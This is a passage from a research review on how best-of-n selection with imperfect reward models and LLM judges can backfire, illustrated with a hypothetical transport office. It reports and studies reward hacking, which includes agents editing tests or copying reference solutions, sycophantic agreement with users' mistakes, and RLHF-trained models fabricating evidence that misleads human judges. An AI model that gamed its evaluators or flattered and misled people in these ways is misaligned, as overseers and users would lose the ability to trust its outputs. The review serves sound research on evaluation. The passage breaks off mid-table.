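The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good plan. The second grows because best-of-n selection can make a plan up to n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. The evaluator's mean squared error on chosen plans can therefore be up to n times its mean squared error on all generated plans, which makes the root-mean-square error up to √n times as large. For example, an evaluator that overrates one plan in 100 by ten points and scores all others perfectly has a root-mean-square error of one point. If the overrated plans outscore the rest, best-of-100 selection chooses one of them 63% of the time.

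Balancing the two terms gives a best n that grows as (1/ε)^(2/3). Ignoring the logarithm, cutting the evaluator's error to an eighth raises the best n about fourfold and lowers the guaranteed limit on the shortfall to about a quarter. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n loses about ε·√n, so it has no better general guarantee of this kind. No selection method can guarantee a shortfall below about a quarter of ε·√C, and their more cautious rule matches that bound up to a constant factor.

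The formula gives a guarantee for the worst case, so the n with the best guarantee does not predict where quality will peak. An evaluator with independent normal errors can have the same ε as one with a few disastrous errors, but the first evaluator's choices keep improving as candidates are added. To use the formula for plans, an office would also have to compare scores with true quality on typical plans, most of which it never carries out. Changing the generator or the prompt changes both ε and C.

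### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers who train a generator on approval scores often subtract a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original model, to stop the generator drifting towards outputs that the evaluator misjudges. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this protection can fail completely if the evaluator's error is heavy-tailed. The trained generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence, while its true quality is no higher than the original's.

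The proof shifts a little probability onto outputs with enormous scores. Suppose that scores average zero and one output in a million scores above 1,000. Training the generator to produce such outputs 1% of the time raises the average score by at least about 10. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, an eighth of the divergence from choosing the best of four outputs. If one output in a trillion scores above a million, producing such outputs once in 100,000 attempts gives a similar gain with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The generator otherwise behaves as before, so average quality hardly changes.

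When errors are light-tailed, extreme outputs are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality can grow without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. They didn't find clear signs of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. But they expect independence to fail in practice, which they suggest explains why OpenAI's experiments on reward-model overoptimization found that quality fell even though reward models look light-tailed.

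The same division holds for an office that approves any plan scoring above a threshold. When errors are independent of quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of approved plans back to the average if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, but keeps increasing it if their tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit. Even unbiased, light-tailed errors can limit the gain if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe an evaluator that scores very good and very bad plans exactly and makes unbiased, normally distributed errors on middling ones. At a high enough threshold, nearly all approved plans are middling ones that the evaluator overrated by chance, and their expected quality stays within one standard deviation of the average.

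Best-of-n limits the damage in one respect, because it can't make a very rare plan far more likely without a large KL divergence. Bringing a one-in-a-million plan up to 1% of winners takes about 10,000 candidates, a divergence of 8.2 nats. A trained generator could produce that plan 1% of the time with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Low KL divergence is therefore more reassuring for best-of-n with a fixed generator than for a generator trained on the scores.

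*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how fast the winning score can grow with the number of candidates, n. If the tails of the score distribution shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), where θ is 2 for a normal distribution and below 1 for a heavy-tailed one, the highest of n scores grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = ½, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 roughly quadruples this limit. The limit does not apply to power-law tails, which are heavier still.

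But even when the score grows slowly, the winner's true quality can fall back to that of the average plan. Gui and colleagues prove that independent errors with exp(−t^θ) tails and θ below 1 are already heavy enough to cause this.

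## How often does best-of-n selection backfire with learned reward models?

In theory, best-of-n selection can keep improving the chosen output, level off or become harmful, so how often it backfires has to be measured. The main obstacle is the number of true quality ratings required. Plotting a curve up to 1,000 candidates takes at least 1,000 ratings on each of many prompts, far more than people can supply. Researchers have instead either used a larger model's ratings in place of people's or chosen tasks whose answers a program can check, and the two approaches give rather different results.

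### A larger model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI took the first approach in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the starting point for most later work. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, so an answer counted as good if this model scored it highly. The gold model marked the better answer in each of many pairs written by a language model. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies then selected the best of n answers, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

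As n grew, the winners' average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's scores for them kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a simple curve fits the gold scores:

R = d(α − βd).

R is the winners' average gold score minus the average for a single random answer. The coefficient α sets how fast selection helps at first, and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence.

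KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so the decline is slow as candidates are added. If the peak came at 64 candidates, the formula implies that selection would lose 13% of the peak gain by 1,000 candidates and 60% by 60,000. It would become worse than a random pick only at around 890,000 candidates. The formula accurately predicted the results of the researchers' later run with 60,000 candidates.

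Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their reason is that independent, normally distributed noise can't produce a falling curve.

They also tested what moves the curve:

- **Reward-model size.** Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached better gold scores. Both coefficients changed smoothly with size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a given size.
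- **Training data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, whereas four times as many comparisons helped considerably.
- **Generator size.** A generator with 6 billion parameters gave better answers to begin with than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from selection. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the proxy overrated its winners by almost the same amount. The experiment compared only these two sizes.

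The gold standard was itself a model, so its scores can be wrong. In one example from the paper, the riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold score for a single prompt can change erratically as the number of answers grows, even though the average over many prompts changes smoothly.

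The experiment by Gao and colleagues measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one of the same family. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score, which comes from the larger model, does not fall. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations between reward models could mean their results don't carry over to real settings. They also note that the experiment leaves out the mistakes of human labellers, who may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

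### More data and noisier labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they drew 8,192 answers for each test prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded each proxy's gold score at the best n. The gain in gold score at this peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before.

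Their theory offers a reason. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is K, the proxy learned from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. The expected gain can then be no more than

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

More selection can help until K reaches roughly log(pM). Beyond that, the data are the limit, because the comparisons contain no further information about which answers are best. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that happens at 6.9 nats, or about 2,700 candidates. This is the maximum useful amount of selection, and a poorly trained proxy may stop helping much sooner.

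People also disagree about which answer is better, whereas Gao's labels were perfectly consistent. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, cite a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues that added 25% label noise, about the level of disagreement among real annotators. With that noise, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates. In a noisy version of the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, yet the peak gain grew with more data much as it had without noise. Noise is therefore most worrying when comparisons are scarce, as they would be for a transport office with a few hundred past plans.

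### Answers that a program can check

Solutions to mathematics and programming problems can be checked without relying on another model's opinion. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) gives an early example of selection backfiring on such problems. It used a 6-billion-parameter verifier, a model trained to judge solutions, to pick among many attempts at each problem. Performance improved up to 400 attempts and then began to fall. The paper suggests that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Most of its tests used 100 attempts because these already gave most of the benefit.

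Gui and colleagues made the broadest recent count, using public data from 2024 in which four language models had each answered the same prompts, with 32 answers per prompt. The five tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science, exam questions from many subjects, short Python programs and following precise instructions. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct more often than the average answer.

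In 59 combinations they were. The six exceptions were all in programming:

| Reward model | Share of right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best number of candidates | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points (uncertain) |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points (uncertain) |
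| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a decline. With Nemotron, InternLM2 7B and Starling, selection made results worse as soon as a second candidate was added. These results fit the rule that a second candidate helps only if the reward model usually scores a right answer above a wrong one. The two reward models that did so more than 50% of the time peaked at two candidates, and the four that did so less than 50% of the time peaked at one.

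Most of these cases therefore differ from the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Those reward models could barely tell good programs from bad ones even before selection, and a simple test on pairs would have raised doubts about all six. Nemotron failed despite having 340 billion parameters.

Gui and colleagues also compared the wrong programs that scored highly with other wrong programs. The high-scoring ones were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and come with a written explanation. They were less likely to include examples or checks. These are correlations, so they don't establish what caused the high scores.

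The results also depended on the generator. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the ones that Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku they were correct 13 points less often. The top-scored programs for each of the other five reward models in the table were also better than average with some generators and worse with others. An evaluator that has worked well with one generator may therefore fail when that generator is replaced.

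### The same answers in a different format

In a closer test, Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, then had four newer reward models score them. When the reward models saw the question and answer in the usual format, none showed a statistically clear decline in the correctness of the selected answers as the number of candidates grew. On a second set of easier problems, correctness peaked at between 12 and 24 candidates and then stayed within a percentage point of the peak, so the extra candidates mostly wasted computing power.

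One reward model, Tulu 3 8B, failed when it scored answers without their questions. Correctness on the MATH problems peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. The missing question is the obvious explanation, but the format may also have contributed, because it presented each answer as a user's message instead of an assistant's reply.

Gui and colleagues separated the two changes by keeping the usual conversation format and replacing the question with a note that it had been left out. Correctness then peaked at 96 candidates, and the later fall of 0.8 points was within the margin of error. Using an unrelated question instead made the model much less accurate, but correctness again showed no clear decline with more candidates. The missing question alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the unusual format probably played an important part. A transport office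 could create the same problem by pasting plans into the wrong field of its evaluation software.

### Results beyond the tested number

Good results with 32 candidates are almost no evidence of how well selection from 1,000 will work. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores would affect 63% of selections from 1,000 candidates but only about 3% of selections from 32. That 3% is less than the margin of error on the decline for Eurus.

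Yano and colleagues tested much larger numbers of candidates. They generated 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, drawn from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. For all four reward models in their detailed results, average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 candidates. The best model's average accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192.

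That average includes a group of problems on which selection does serious harm. On the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, the same reward model's accuracy was about 16% up to several hundred candidates, then fell to 4.9% at 8,192. These figures indicate how bad the decline can get, not how common it is, because the cases were singled out for reward hacking. The 4.9% figure also rests on very few answers, since more than half of all draws of 8,192 candidates include the single highest-scoring answer in the pool.

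An imperfect evaluator more often limits the gains from best-of-n selection than makes results worse. As the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that at least one is correct, but Yano and colleagues found that accuracy often fell further behind what a perfect evaluator would have achieved. An office could get better results with every increase in n and still pass over most of the good plans it generates.

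### Language models as judges

There are fewer measurements of how language-model judges behave as n grows. *Time to REFLECT* found that they are less accurate when there are several flawed alternatives, but lower accuracy doesn't by itself make selection harmful.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges from several model families on the same 1,920 programs, using best-of-16 selection and automatic tests as the standard. Whether a judge overrated or underrated the winners depended on how strict or lenient its instructions were, not on how many programs were correct. Requiring judges to commit to their own solution before scoring improved the results for every judge that could solve the task, but worsened them for a small one that couldn't. The inflation figures measure how far the judges misjudged the winners, not whether the best of 16 was better than a random program.

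A more reassuring result comes from AI agents that work through a task in many steps. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a language model chose among 4 or 8 candidates for each step, and agents completed a larger proportion of tasks. The researchers used another language model to check whether agents had succeeded by cheating, for example by editing the tests or copying the reference solution. It flagged only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, including 9 at n = 4 and 4 at n = 8. In one of them, the selector kept choosing steps that downloaded and read the reference solution. However, eight candidates is a small number, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) found that selection increasingly favoured robot actions with over-optimistic scores as n grew.

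### Where reversal is most likely

With up to a few dozen candidates and checkable answers, best-of-n selection does not appear to lower average quality often. Gui and colleagues found clear harm in 4 of 65 combinations, or about 6%. That rate is for reward models and generators from 2024, and it depends on the choice of tasks, since all four cases came from the only programming task.

Most of the clear failures at small n involved weak evaluators that had learned from noisy labels, received input in an unfamiliar format, or ranked programs little better than chance. For larger n, the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that average quality fell, while Yano and colleagues found that it rose up to 8,192 candidates. Yano and colleagues used newer and mostly larger reward models, which probably helped, but the two studies also measured quality differently. Gao and colleagues used another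 model to score open-ended answers, while Yano and colleagues counted correct solutions.

None of these experiments selected among plans like the transport office's. Such plans resemble programs more than mathematics answers in one respect, because the evaluator has to predict from a written description how something will work, and polish is easier to see than a hidden fault. But the office can't run a new bus network against a set of tests before relying on it, as a programmer can with the winning program.

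## Do evaluators favour convincing answers over correct ones?

An evaluator who can't check a plan has to judge it by how convincing it is. This often works, because correct answers tend to be easier to defend. But selection also favours anything else that persuades the evaluator, such as a confident tone, a lot of detail or agreement with what the evaluator already believes. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by asking questions with known answers, then checking whether the answers that people and models approved were correct.

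### Replies that agree with a mistake

A sycophantic language model tells users what they want to hear, for example by accepting a false claim instead of correcting it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether evaluators encourage this. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The evaluator, the preference model that Anthropic used to train its Claude 2 assistant, compared a persuasive sycophantic reply with a brief correction that only contradicted the user and a longer one that explained the mistake. The sycophantic reply was the one that a second preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

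The Claude 2 preference model chose the sycophantic reply over the brief correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects polish, since the sycophantic reply was selected from thousands of attempts, while a person wrote the brief correction once. The model usually preferred the longer correction to the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the longer corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

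Sharma and colleagues then tested selection directly. They told a model to write sycophantic replies, drew 4,096 of them for each misconception and let the preference model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies it picked were still sycophantic. An ideal evaluator that always prefers a truthful reply would have reduced that to about 25%. So for roughly a quarter of these misconceptions none of the replies was truthful, and for about half at least one was, but the preference model chose a sycophantic reply.

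Even so, selection reduced sycophancy. The generator had instructions to agree with the user, and choosing among its replies made the result more truthful on average. In another test, the researchers chose among up to 32 replies from a model without such instructions, and the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The preference model favoured truth only weakly, and selection worked better still when the researchers added a one-line request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored.

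### When selection increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how an evaluator can reduce sycophancy overall and still increase it on many questions. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the reply's score quantile. Best-of-n selection changes the probability of a sycophantic answer by

n·Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹),

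where Cov is the covariance over the generator's replies to that prompt. Sycophancy therefore rises if the average of Uⁿ⁻¹ is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. With two candidates, this comes down to which group ranks higher on average. With many candidates, Uⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except near the top of the ranking, so only the highest-scoring replies matter.

For example, suppose the head of the transport office believes that slow drivers cause the late buses, when the real cause is traffic. Suppose also that 60% of the top 5% of plans by score are based on this mistaken diagnosis, but only 10% of the other plans are. A plan picked at random then has a 12.5% chance of being based on it. The chance rises to 38% for the highest-scoring of 16 plans and 58% for the highest-scoring of 64.

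Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score replies that agree with a user's mistake higher than replies that correct it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. With best-of-n selection, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the rest.

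This fits the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, and it means that selection can do harm on a large minority of questions even when the average falls. However, the average score is only a rough guide to selection from many candidates, because a few agreeing replies with very high scores can matter more than the average.

### What human preferences reward

Reward models learn from people's choices, so their bias towards convincing answers may start there. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such choices from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers pick the more helpful of two replies. A language model labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about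 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

Agreement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded three datasets of human choices on both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable reply minus how often they chose the less agreeable one.

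| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowd-workers acting as the user | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | visitors to a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Where they differed, people only weakly preferred the more agreeable one, and much of that preference was for agreement with true claims. This weakens the common explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if most of the claims are true, a reward model could learn to favour agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. They examined only people's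 choices and did not train reward models on them.

The last column suggests that the results depend heavily on who is judging. When a user's moral claim was invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured the more agreeable reply, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge replies to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the HH-RLHF figure fits it less well, since those workers also judged replies as if the requests were their own. The datasets also differ in their models, questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

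Model judges can acquire the same bias from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring criteria for twenty values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to satisfy such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they picked values at random, the differences went in both directions.

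Sycophantic candidates can also become more common before any selection. Across 14 models, adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An office that describes its director's opinions in the prompt may therefore get more plans that match them.

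### One adviser or two

Whether selecting for persuasiveness helps or hurts can depend on whether anyone argues back. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people and language models act as judges, answering hard questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Other language models, which could read the story, advised the judges.

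In one arrangement, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two advisers debated, each defending a different answer. Both lasted three rounds with the same total word limit, and software marked which quotations came from the story.

| Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two advisers in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
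| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

To make the advisers more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated up to 32 versions of an argument and had a language model pick the one most likely to win over a judge. As the number of versions grew, model judges became less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate with two. Gains in persuasiveness levelled off at about 16 versions. The human judges saw only arguments chosen from 16 versions, so the experiment shows that debate helped people, but it doesn't show how the number of versions affected their judgments.

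A little arithmetic shows how a single adviser can win more approval while the judge gets worse. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

½ + ½(a − b),

where a is the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and b the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. Suppose better arguments raise a from 85% to 90% and b from 50% to 70%. The adviser's approval rate rises from 67.5% to 80%, but the judge's accuracy falls from 67.5% to 60%. An adviser who could always persuade the judge would reduce accuracy to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

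In Khan and colleagues' study, selection improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones, perhaps because the models already argued well for right answers and had less room to improve.

Only one side can win a debate, so making both sides more persuasive can't raise both approval rates. In these debates, the side with the right answer gained more, most likely because the story contained evidence for it. The more persuasive debaters used more genuine quotations, and a debater with a wrong answer has to explain away whatever the opponent quotes. When human judges chose wrongly, the usual cause was a weak case for the right answer, often because the debater had picked poor quotations.

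In this experiment, every version of an argument defended the same answer, so selection changed only the presentation. The transport office's candidate plans propose different things, so selection there can also improve the substance. The single-adviser result is therefore a reason to be wary of well-written cases for bad plans, but it doesn't imply that choosing among plans will make them worse.

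*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already held strong views. The 68 participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease before and after a discussion with GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser that was wrong about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

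The participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad. By the end of the single-adviser sessions, they agreed with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. But when a participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, about half of the sessions ended with the wrong answer.

Debate led to much higher final accuracy than a single adviser among people with mainstream views (71% against 56%). Among sceptics the difference was smaller (69% against 64%) and could have been due to chance. The experiment didn't select among several versions of each argument, so it supports debate as a format but doesn't show how debate performs when there are more candidates to select from.

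### Replies chosen to change minds

Most experiments on convincing answers use a judge who is trying to find the truth. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were simply having a conversation. British adults discussed a political issue with a model that tried to persuade them, and they rated their agreement with its position from 0 to 100. To make some of the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system generated 12 replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

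For two open models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, a small loss equivalent to about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. It raised the smaller model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, making this 8-billion-parameter model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

Selection had a smaller effect with the leading commercial models of the time. It had no clear effect in one experiment and added 0.80 points in the other, for a combined gain of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may be more alike, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. If so, a more consistent generator limits this kind of selection, just as near-identical plans do.

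The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, inaccurate ones gave no extra advantage. They conclude that persuasive models give more information, and that errors come with it.

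Extra claims can explain only part of the effect of selection. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, and across different prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point effect.

The experiment measured changes in belief, not approval. Nobody rated the replies or chose among them, and on political questions a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment is relevant to approval filters because the reward model didn't factor in accuracy, and accuracy fell. An office that scored plans by how well they persuaded councillors could expect longer lists of facts, with no assurance that anyone had checked them.

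### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report a striking gap between approval and correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a generator to produce outputs that a model of human judgement scores highly. The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to assess a program, which they could run and test.

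Training made people approve more outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table gives results for three training signals. The column for wrong outputs covers only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved | People's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a model of how people judged similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
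| Questions, with a model of general preferences from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the question-answering model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few tests people tried, even when it failed the full set. The judges were still careful, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs after it. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled people far less often.

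A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. It found that the reward models for the questions were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The generator was given only the start of each passage during training, and for about 86–88% of the questions, that excerpt didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Some of the programming problems were also cut short.

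When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the question-answering experiments with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer, correctness rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose too. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often have limited information.

The repeat covered only one of the three training signals, included no human judges, and changed several things at once. In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning step but again cut the passages short for the generator and hid them from the reward model. Correctness stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it can't be the only reason the model learned to exploit the reward model.

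The human judgements are still useful as measurements, since people who had the passage approved more wrong answers after the generator's training. But the generator had trained against an evaluator that couldn't see the facts, so the effect may not be the same size with better-designed training. A transport office would create similar conditions if its evaluator read the plans but never the traffic data.

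*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results show that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but they don't show that raters mistook false claims for true ones.

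### When approval tracks the truth

Approval is most reliable when the evaluator can check the claims that decide the question. Khan and colleagues tested this by varying what the advisers could present. Model judges did worst when they saw only arguments, better when they saw arguments with verified quotations, and best when they saw only the quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side that was wrong. An office could apply this by having its evaluator score a plan's sources and calculations before reading the argument for it.

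Checks help only if faulty work is unlikely to pass them by accident. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests a judge had written. Similarly, every figure in a plan's budget can be correct even if the plan depends on a bad forecast.

Expertise also helps if the evaluator has time to use it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with about 76% for one that relied on a debate. People who can read the story get at least 89% of such questions right. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the judges had the passage but only three minutes, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the generator's training.

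An evaluator's confidence can show which verdicts need a second look, but only in some settings. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements that people made with at least 75% confidence after a debate, 94% were right, and about two-thirds of the questions remained. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, training the model led people to approve more wrong answers with complete confidence, so a confidence threshold would have let more wrong answers through.

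Opposed advisers help when one of them is right and has evidence to show it. Both debate experiments guaranteed this by having one side always defend the right answer. But forty bus plans may all share a flaw, and then no rival has a reason to mention it. Debate is also more likely to settle whether a road is wide enough for a bus lane, which either side can measure, than whether passengers will come back once the buses run on time, because the evidence for that doesn't exist yet.

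## Do approved plans hold up when they are carried out?

A plan's quality depends on future events, which an evaluator has to predict, whereas someone with enough time could check whether a program works. Testing the prediction requires carrying out the plan and comparing the result with the score that got it approved. This is expensive, and few researchers have done it for more than one or two plans.

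### What the evaluator has to predict

A plan usually depends on several things going right. Suppose a new bus network needs funding, a punctual contractor, enough drivers, working ticket machines and passengers who come back. If each has an independent 80% chance, the plan has a 33% chance of working. An evaluator who puts each chance at 90% will put the plan's chance at 59%. For a simpler plan with only one condition, the same optimism turns 80% into 90%. An evaluator who is slightly too optimistic about each condition therefore overestimates the complicated plan's chance by more.

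The text of a plan also leaves out what can only be learned by carrying it out. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, ran a blind comparison of 26 pairs of research ideas. Each pair contained the version researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in 10 pairs, and letting the judge look up other work didn't prevent this. Some of those rewrites may be better. But researchers often settle on a detail because the alternative failed, and a reader of the finished text can't see that.

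### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the most direct test on written plans. In the study, 43 recruited researchers carried out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Each participant chose some preferred topics and then received a random idea from one of them, without knowing where it came from. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

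The AI ideas had already been filtered. In the earlier study that produced them, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a language model ranked the roughly 200 distinct ideas in each pool of 4,000 by comparing them in pairs. The human ideas came from 49 researchers and were not selected from a comparable pool. Expert reviewers scored both kinds as proposals, and the table below lists those scores as "before".

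Participants had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each submitted their code and a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 new expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the finished projects on a closely matching form. Each project received four or five reviews.

| Rating (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change |
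|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
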